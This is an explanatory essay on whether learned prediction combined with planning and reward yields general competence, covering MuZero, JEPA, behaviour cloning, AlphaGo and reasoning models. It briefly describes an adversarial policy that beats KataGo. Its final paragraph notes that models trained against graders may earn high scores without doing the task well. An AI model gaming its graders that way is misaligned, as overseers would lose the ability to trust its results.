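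MuZero is the best-known system to use this freedom. Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020). One network turns the recent screens or board positions into an internal state. Another takes that state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third estimates the state's value and which actions are promising (the policy). Tree search uses these predictions to choose a move. DeepMind trained all three networks together to predict reward, value and policy accurately several moves ahead. The training did not require the internal state to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

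MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games without being given the rules, as AlphaZero was, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. This is strong evidence that a learned model can support planning even if it compresses the agent's observations poorly. But MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, for much the same reason as DeepMind's 2015 agent, and DeepMind trained a separate MuZero for each game. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's models were unreliable for judging policies unlike those that produced its training data, which limited how much planning could further improve its play.

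### Predicting in a learned representation

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants a model that is more general than MuZero's but doesn't have to predict every detail. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he points out that much of what a camera records is unpredictable. When a car drives past a tree, the car's path is fairly easy to predict, but nobody can predict how each leaf will move. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves.

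LeCun's alternative is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the present and future scenes into lists of numbers. Another predicts the future list from the present one and any action the agent takes. Training reduces the gap between the predicted list and the real one, so the encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the leaves. But it could also give every scene the same list, which would be perfectly predictable but useless, so training needs some way to keep the lists informative. In LeCun's full design, a planner searches for actions whose predicted results score well on a mixture of built-in drives and learned estimates.

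LeCun's proposal still joins a predictor to a planner, so he disagrees with Legg mainly about what to predict. The disagreement is serious because a JEPA assigns no probability to the raw data, so it has no log loss in the usual sense and can't serve as a lossless compressor. If LeCun is right, prediction and planning could be enough even though compressing everything is a poor way to learn to predict.

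The largest robot test so far is in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a model to predict the effects of the robot's actions. To move an object, the robot receives a picture of the desired result. It searches for the movements whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, makes the first one and plans again. In laboratories that did not appear in its training data, it picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of trials, depending on the object. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement, while a planner using a model that generates video needed about four minutes. The robot had no reward and no training on the particular task, but people did part of the planning by supplying intermediate pictures for it to aim at.

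*LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, addresses the problem of encoders that discard all information about their input. It trains the encoder and predictor together directly from pixels, with one term that rewards accurate prediction and another that keeps the encoder's outputs spread out. The model has only about 15 million parameters and plans competitively on fairly simple control tasks. The method is easier to train than earlier versions but still a long way from general competence.

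Beckmann and colleagues made a more direct comparison in the taxi world. They trained one small network on random walks with next-token prediction alone, and another that also had to predict its own next internal state. A probe correctly identified which intersection a street leads to 82% of the time in the first network and 95% in the second. The extra objective produced a clearly better map, but raised success on the detour test only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

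## What goes wrong when a sequence predictor is made to act?

Builders can also leave out the planner and have a network trained on records of skilled behaviour take the actions it predicts. Researchers call this *behaviour cloning*. If it worked in general, a good predictor would need almost nothing more to handle sequential decision making, the second half of Hutter's theory.

### Two agents that only predict

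Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, found a way to ask a cloned agent for better behaviour than the average of its data. They labelled each action in logs of Atari games and simulated robots with the total reward earned from then until the end of the episode. They then trained a Transformer to predict each action from this total and the recent history. To run the agent, they set a high target for the total, such as an expert's score, then repeatedly carried out the predicted action and reduced the target by any reward earned.

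The network did not plan or estimate values, yet it averaged 74.7 on nine sets of simulated-robot data, where an expert scores 100. Plain cloning averaged 46.4, and CQL, a leading reinforcement learning method for recorded data, averaged 63.9. Much of the gain may have come from imitating the better records, because cloning only the highest-scoring part of the data often worked about as well.

A year later, DeepMind tried cloning on a much wider range of tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) described Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. They turned all its data into one stream of tokens and trained it to predict the text and the actions, though not the images it saw. At the start of a task, Gato received part of a successful demonstration to show it what to do.

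Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks, where 0% is random play and 100% is the expert for that task. Most of these experts were reinforcement learning agents, each trained on one task, and the ones that supplied the Atari data scored higher than Gato. So one predictor can learn hundreds of skills, but Gato learned most of them from agents that had acquired them through reinforcement learning.

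### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

By then, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report by DeepMind researchers, had shown that cloning can fail even when the predictor is perfect. Its co-authors included Legg, Hutter, Veness and four of the people who built Gato.

The paper's main example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. A good predictor trained on these records gives each box a probability of 0.5 at first. Once it sees the expert open the left box, it correctly predicts the prize with near certainty.

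Now the predictor has to choose. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random, say the left. The sequence then contains "left", just as it would if the expert had chosen, and the predictor again assigns the prize a probability near 1, although the true probability is still 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

The mistake is one factor in Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ be the hidden arrangement, $a$ the action and $o$ what the agent then observes. The predictor calculates

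$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

where $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the chance that the expert would take this action in this arrangement. That factor is informative when the expert acts. When the agent picks blindly, its choice has nothing to do with the arrangement, so the factor should go:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

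The notation $do(a)$ marks the action as an *intervention*, something the agent imposed on the world. The agent does not treat the fact that it acted as evidence, so the probability now stays at 0.5 until the box opens. It still learns from the action's effects. If a frog jumps out, the agent can conclude that the prize is in the other box.

Adding a planner to the deluded predictor would not help. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the frog 0, and the agent can look inside first, which reduces its reward by 1. Looking first yields 9, while guessing yields 5 on average. But the predictor predicts a reward of 10 for whichever box the planner considers, so the planner never looks first.

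The error grows over repeated choices. In another example, an expert pulls the best of five levers 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose a cloned agent pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. The probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 0.2 to about 0.08. If the agent treats its own pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 0.33, because the expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best, while a failure is only three times as likely if it isn't. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the cloned agent settled on a wrong lever, and in one of those it pulled the same bad lever 19 times. When the agent treated its past actions as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

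More data and lower log loss do not fix this, because the deluded predictions are the best possible ones for the records. AIXI avoids the problem because it treats actions as inputs to its candidate programs and eliminates a program only when it mispredicts observations or rewards.

The delusion does little harm when the observations reveal the hidden fact, as they would if the boxes were glass. Many real tasks are like this, which may be why Gato worked as well as it did. Conversation is a harder case. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers again when asked. Its first answer was a guess, but in the text it looks the same as a statement by someone who had read the menu.

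Their remedy is to let the agent choose during training, then have an informed expert show it what the right action would have been. Recordings can't supply this feedback. If the agent opens the left box where the recorded expert opened the right one, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Another recording that begins with "left" probably comes from a game in which the prize was on the left. Ortega and colleagues said that learning from recordings alone was an open problem and that any solution would need assumptions about what the recordings leave out.

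### Asking for luck

Decision Transformer has a related weakness. Suppose a safe choice always returns 1, while a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, for an average of −3.5. When asked for a return of 10, the model predicts the action taken in records with that return, which is always the gamble, so it gambles every time. The losing gambles don't affect this prediction because their records have a return of −5.

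Asking for 1 would work here, but often even the right target doesn't help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) includes a second gamble that pays exactly 1 half the time and averages −2.5. If the records contain both gambles and the safe choice equally often, a third of the episodes that earned 1 came from the second gamble. A model asked for 1 therefore chooses that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

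Sometimes no target reward makes the model choose well. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, say, and a bad one with probability 0.1. Otherwise the reward is 0. If the people in the records chose the bad action 90% of the time, rewarded bad choices are as common as rewarded good ones. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore picks the good action only half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always picking it would average 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other possible target, is worse.

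Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that asking for a return produces the best behaviour if the environment is nearly deterministic, the target is right and enough of the records reach it. Even without randomness, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. The model learns from whole episodes, so in general it can't join the good first half of one to the good second half of another. *Dynamic programming*, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, can do this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes these limitations as fundamental.

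Ortega and colleagues trace the luck problem to the same source as self-delusion. Choosing a target return is an action, but a model that conditions on a return of 10 treats the target as evidence that the gamble will pay off in this episode.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups that reflect what the agent did but carry no information about its luck. It labels each record with its group's average return, then trains the model to act for a given label. The first gamble is now labelled −3.5 and the safe choice 1, so the model makes the safe choice when asked for the highest label. At Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary method and 0.61 for CQL. *ACT* (2023) instead uses dynamic programming to estimate how much better an action is than the alternatives, and conditions on that estimate. Both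 methods restore the average over possible outcomes that a planner would calculate.

### How small errors grow

Cloned agents can also drift away from the situations in their data. Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake on one step in a thousand while the car stays where the expert drove. If the car always stayed there, the driver would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps. But the first mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went. If the driver then gets every later step wrong, the average rises to about 5.

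*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general bound: an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's route can lead to as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, so doubling the length of the drive can quadruple the mistakes. In the paper's solution, DAgger, the learner drives, the expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on these answers along with the earlier data. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, as long as the expert could have recovered from them.

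DAgger resembles Ortega and colleagues' remedy, but the two address different faults. Predicting the expert perfectly would leave a driver with little need for DAgger, but it would not prevent self-delusion.

The quadratic bound had long made cloning look hopeless for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the earlier analysis was too pessimistic about cloning with log loss. If the class of models includes the expert's exact policy and total reward stays on a fixed scale, the agent's shortfall need not grow with the length of the task. Log loss adds up over a whole episode, so a low total means that entire episodes will resemble the expert's, with little drift. A low count of wrong guesses does not guarantee this. The result is one of the better theoretical arguments for training on compression. In experiments with a simulated walking robot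 and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the cloned agents worse.

The condition is hard to meet, because no network is likely to contain the exact policy of everyone who wrote the web. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without it, errors can again grow with sequence length, even when the same class contains a much better model. Any training objective that adds up a loss for each token has this problem in the worst case. The recordings contain enough information to avoid the problem, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid it fully, even for a simple class of models.

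The problem is worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the errors of a robot trained to imitate recorded demonstrations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from these recordings can prevent this.

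Language models drift in a way that looks much like self-delusion. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in the main test was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns.

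The researchers then replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they too became less accurate after one with errors. A good predictor of text should behave this way, because a page of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. But this behavior is a fault in an agent that is trying to get the sum right, and better prediction does not remove it.

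### Learning from one's own actions

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this fault, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may make a model less inclined to continue whatever text it is given. Another possibility is that the models worked out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped ordinary models, so the training may not fully explain the difference.

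Training an agent on its own actions will probably help with the other faults too. If it picks boxes blindly, it finds the prize half the time, so its experience contradicts the delusion. If it gambles, it loses nine times for every win, and it trains on all ten results. A driver that leaves the road during training gets data about being off the road.

Such an agent can also improve on its teachers by trying moves that nobody recorded. Cloning aims only to match the expert, and asking for a high return works reliably only when the records already contain it. To find better moves, the agent needs a reward or an expert's judgment to identify which ones are good, as well as somewhere to make mistakes safely.

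*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a more recent Gato-style agent built on a language model that also processes images. After training on demonstrations, the agent "rarely exhibits robustness to mistakes". Its developers added reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts, as *OmniActor* (2025) notes. The finished agent picked up objects in 83% of trials in simulated scenes it had not seen before.

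Long tasks remain difficult for language-model agents. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested them in a survival game with a persistent world. Most eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They did worse when nothing signalled an error, overlooking details they had read much earlier and leaving out final steps that had no progress counter. An agent can learn from a mistake only if it can observe the consequences and connect them to what it did, and a forgotten step may have no consequences until much later.

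In theory, fixing these faults requires nothing beyond compression and sequential decision making. AIXI's equation keeps the agent's actions separate from its evidence, averages over chance outcomes and replans from whatever situation those actions produce. Plain sequence training teaches a model to continue a single stream of actions and observations, without recording which of them the agent caused. Legg's "another step" therefore has to include keeping track of what the agent caused. Adding search to a trained predictor is not always enough, as the planner that never pays to look in the box shows.

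## What have systems that join prediction to search and reward achieved?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, far too many for a search to examine every sequence of moves, and nobody had written a reliable rule for judging who is ahead in the middle of a game. AlphaGo learned to predict the likely moves and the likely winner, and used those predictions to guide its search.

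### How AlphaGo searched

Silver, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind described the design in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). They trained a *policy network* on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it learned to predict the next move correctly 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from its wins and losses. They used these games to train a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position.

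AlphaGo used the same kind of tree search as MC-AIXI, with a different formula for deciding which moves to try. At each point it chose the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the move so far, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the number of tries for all moves at that point. MC-AIXI gave every neglected action the same bonus. Here the bonus is proportional to $P$, so the search hardly looks at moves that a strong player would be unlikely to make.

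The search can still come to favor an unlikely move. Suppose $c$ is 5 and the search has run 10,000 simulations. It has tried the obvious move, with a $P$ of 0.5, 6,000 times for an average of 0.50, which gives a total of about 0.54. It has tried another move, with a $P$ of 0.0001, only once, but that try scored 0.60, which gives a total of about 0.63. The search therefore tries the unlikely move again, and keeps trying it as long as its results stay good.

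Commentators at first took AlphaGo's famous 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol for a mistake. *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Cade Metz, Wired, 2016) reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand. A program that only imitated its training data would almost never have made it. AlphaGo did because its search and its value network, which had learned from wins and losses, rated the move highly even though a human was unlikely to play it.

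Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given a one in ten thousand chance of being played, and AlphaGo lost. The search uses the predictor to skip hopeless moves, so it can also miss a brilliant reply that the predictor rates as unlikely.

### Learning to predict its own search

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started with random play, and its single network learned both the policy and the value from games against itself. For each position, it ran a search and recorded the share of simulations $\pi(a)$ that went to each move $a$. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

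$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the result the network predicted and $p(a)$ is its probability for the move. The second term is log loss. The network learns to predict which moves its own search will favour, and because the search usually plays better than the network alone, the network improves. The next search then starts from better predictions.

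AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level in each game within 24 hours. It also defeated Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. With good predictions, AlphaZero needed to examine only about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million.

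AlphaGo Zero still needed some search. DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports that it reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for every one it loses. When it played the network's top-rated move without searching, its rating fell to 3,055. These ratings imply that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. But 3,055 is only slightly below the rating of the 2015 AlphaGo that beat the European champion using its full search. Training had built into the network's predictions much of what earlier versions had to find by searching.

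This is the best example of prediction and planning reinforcing each other, in a setting that suits them very well. The rules of the game provide a perfect world model, every game ends with a clear result, and the program can play millions of games at no risk. The generality is also limited. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's design works for three games but that a network trained on one of them can't play another well. (MuZero later did without the rules.)

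Even in Go, a superhuman program can misjudge some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program similar in design to AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by getting it to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. The opponent was otherwise a poor player, and human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help. Self-play rarely produced such positions, so KataGo's network had not learned to evaluate them, and its search relied on the network's evaluations.

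### Chess without search

A network that learns to predict the results of a search may not need the search after training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion evaluations. They then trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the network rates each legal move once and picks the best, without looking at the opponent's replies.

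It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, and about 2,300 against other programs.

The chess network built by Ruoss and colleagues relies on search that Stockfish did in advance. Its 15 billion evaluations, at 50 milliseconds each, would take about 24 years on a single processor. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a Transformer. Almost every position after the opening is new, so the network has to generalise from Stockfish's judgments of other positions rather than just recall stored results.

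The network had trouble finishing games it was already winning. When nearly every move has a predicted chance of winning close to 100%, a network that receives only the current board can move its pieces back and forth indefinitely without delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the network gave each of its top five moves a chance of winning above 99%. Their player thus used a little search to carry a plan through to the end.

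Search during play and computation during training can partly replace each other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones found that a program for the board game Hex could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search if it had ten times more training. More training is worthwhile when a system will often reuse what it learns, as in a game that people play millions of times, but a new problem that comes up only once may take less computation to solve by search. Ruoss and colleagues note that the strongest chess engines still combine search with a trained network.

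### Training on answers a program can check

Language models have no equivalent of the rules of chess, but a program can check the answers to some of the questions people ask them. Developers use this to train *reasoning models*. They start with a pretrained language model and use reinforcement learning to make it write out a long chain of working before it answers. Most companies publish little about their methods. The main exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

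DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, which received no examples of good reasoning after pretraining. It tried each mathematics or programming problem several times. A simple program checked the final answer or ran the code, and gave one reward for a correct result and another, with equal weight, for using the right format. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the training signal is

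$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

Leaving format aside, suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the four correct ones earn a reward of 1 each while the rest earn 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives each correct attempt a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the others less likely, without identifying which steps were good.

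R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and go back to try a different approach, although nobody had shown it how. The finished model, R1, scored 79.8%. To train it, DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. It then ran more rounds of training with human preferences as part of the reward.

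These models search very differently from AlphaGo. DeepSeek tried tree search but gave up on it. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a sentence can continue in a vast number of ways, and DeepSeek could not train a value network that judged unfinished reasoning well enough to guide the search. R1 instead writes a single sequence of text in which it may propose an idea, work out the consequences and abandon it. Training on reward has produced something that works like planning without a separate planner. This is encouraging for Legg's idea that decision making is one more step after prediction, although the step was further training rather than the explicit search he described.

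### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The pretrained model might already have had most of this ability, in which case the reward only taught it to use its better methods more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when $k$ was small, but fewer when $k$ was large.

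A simple example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while the trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 10%. With $k$ attempts, the trained model still scores 50%, but the base model's expected score is $1-0.9^k$, which passes 50% at the seventh attempt and reaches 99.5% at the fiftieth. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

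Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, did add new methods.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding answers at random raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, but they seem to have strengthened a habit of reasoning in computer code that the model had picked up during pretraining. The method failed on other families of models.

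Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 63% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$. But guessing can't explain the whole result, because Yue and colleagues also found the reversal in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

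Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, Liu, Diao and colleagues found the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum. The order of problems would matter under DeepSeek's formula because, if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.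 Training on easier problems can raise the model's chance of occasionally solving harder ones.

Some of this dispute is about what "new" means. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly outside its range. AlphaZero's random starting network could likewise have played a perfect game of chess by luck, but it didn't yet know how to play. For practical purposes, an ability is new if the base model would need a billion attempts to show it, but not if it appears in one attempt out of ten. Most of the gains that Yue and colleagues examined look like abilities the base model already showed fairly often, while the longer runs contain some that it would almost never have shown.

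Either answer is compatible with the two-part view, since pretraining and reinforcement learning are its two parts, but the dispute affects how much builders can expect from each. If reward mostly brings out what the predictor already contains, progress depends on better prediction, as Legg suggested. This is plausible because right-or-wrong rewards carry so little information. A few million of them supply less than a megabyte, whereas DeepSeek's base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. AlphaZero got far more information from each game because its search supplied a target for every move.

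### How far the combination had come by December 2026

*FrontierMath* is a set of unpublished math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

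Progress on longer tasks has been almost as fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 from 2023 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 from August 2025, though a later correction cut recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks were too short for reliable estimates beyond that. Most of METR's tasks involve software and can be scored by a program, so they are similar to the tasks reasoning models train on.

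ARC-AGI-3 more directly tests how models handle unfamiliar situations. It puts a model into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores it on how many actions it needs. The formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets only 1% for that level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while every leading model scored below 1%.

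By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its actions. More models followed in the autumn. The table compares each model's score on the standard harness, which is the same for every company, with its highest score on the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition's December results.

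| Model | ARC Prize's date | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 70.3% | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The games required players to explore, model the rules, guess the goal and plan, so this is about the best evidence so far that compression and sequential decision making together can handle new environments. ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI. Unlike the real world, the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals.

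GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but not on a test of office work that involves finding and analysing figures in real spreadsheets and reports. By OpenAI's own account, it answered 62.5% of the questions on that test correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

### Same model, different memory

Astra's two scores came from the same trained network. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise the earlier part of a long session (*compaction*). Using the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

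With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Access to earlier events in the game evidently mattered more than how long the model reasoned about each move. TNW also corrected its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

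OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same features, retained reasoning and compaction, had raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

AIXI has no such problem, because it consults its complete history in every cycle. The adapter can therefore be seen as restoring something the theory assumes. But builders had to design it, and without it Astra lost more than a third of its score. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, sensibly counted general features available to every customer but not a harness made for the benchmark.

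Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built the first kind. Their harness, Schema, has a language model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. This is close to AIXI, which keeps the programs that reproduce its history and plans with them. Zeng and colleagues report 95.35% for Sol on the public games without changing the model's weights. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and they reran low-scoring games and kept the better attempt.

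In Schema, people decided that the model should work this way, but Astra, a network trained on text and reward, sometimes did so without being told. When ARC Prize let it run its own code, it built a predictor and a planner for a game it had never seen. It wrote a maze solver, added programs for combat and for moving guards, and then wrote another to check its predictions against what it observed.

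### What else these systems contain

All of these systems contain more than a predictor and a planner. By the standard set at the start, the additional parts count against the practical claim only where builders had to design a mechanism that more training would not have produced.

Human data is not such a mechanism, since a predictor has to learn from something. AlphaGo Zero did better without it, winning all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Nobody has shown that a system could reach broad competence without human data. R1-Zero started from a model that had already been trained on much of what people have written, and the dispute over pass@k suggests that most of its ability came from that training.

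Tools such as a code interpreter also fit easily into the two-part view. They are part of the environment, and calling one is an action whose result the agent observes. Using a calculator doesn't make a person less intelligent. The case is less clear when the tool does the planning, as Stockfish did for the chess Transformer in won positions.

*Memory scaffolds* have a better claim to be a third ingredient. AIXI's planner needs its history, so memory serves the other two, but training has not made the Provider Adapter unnecessary. The gap between harnesses was 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and still about 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, the winning paper in the 2026 ARC Prize, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. Such a record lasts for one game, and getting a system to keep learning for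 months is a separate problem.

Graders provide the reward that the theory leaves unspecified. One line of code can check an AIME answer, but nobody can write a similar check for a good legal argument or a promising scientific theory. Developers therefore use human ratings or scores from another model, and a model in training may learn to get high scores without doing the task well. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for R1-Zero for this reason. The difficulty of grading is a limit on the decision-making part rather than a sign of a missing third part, but it restricts the tasks on which the method works.

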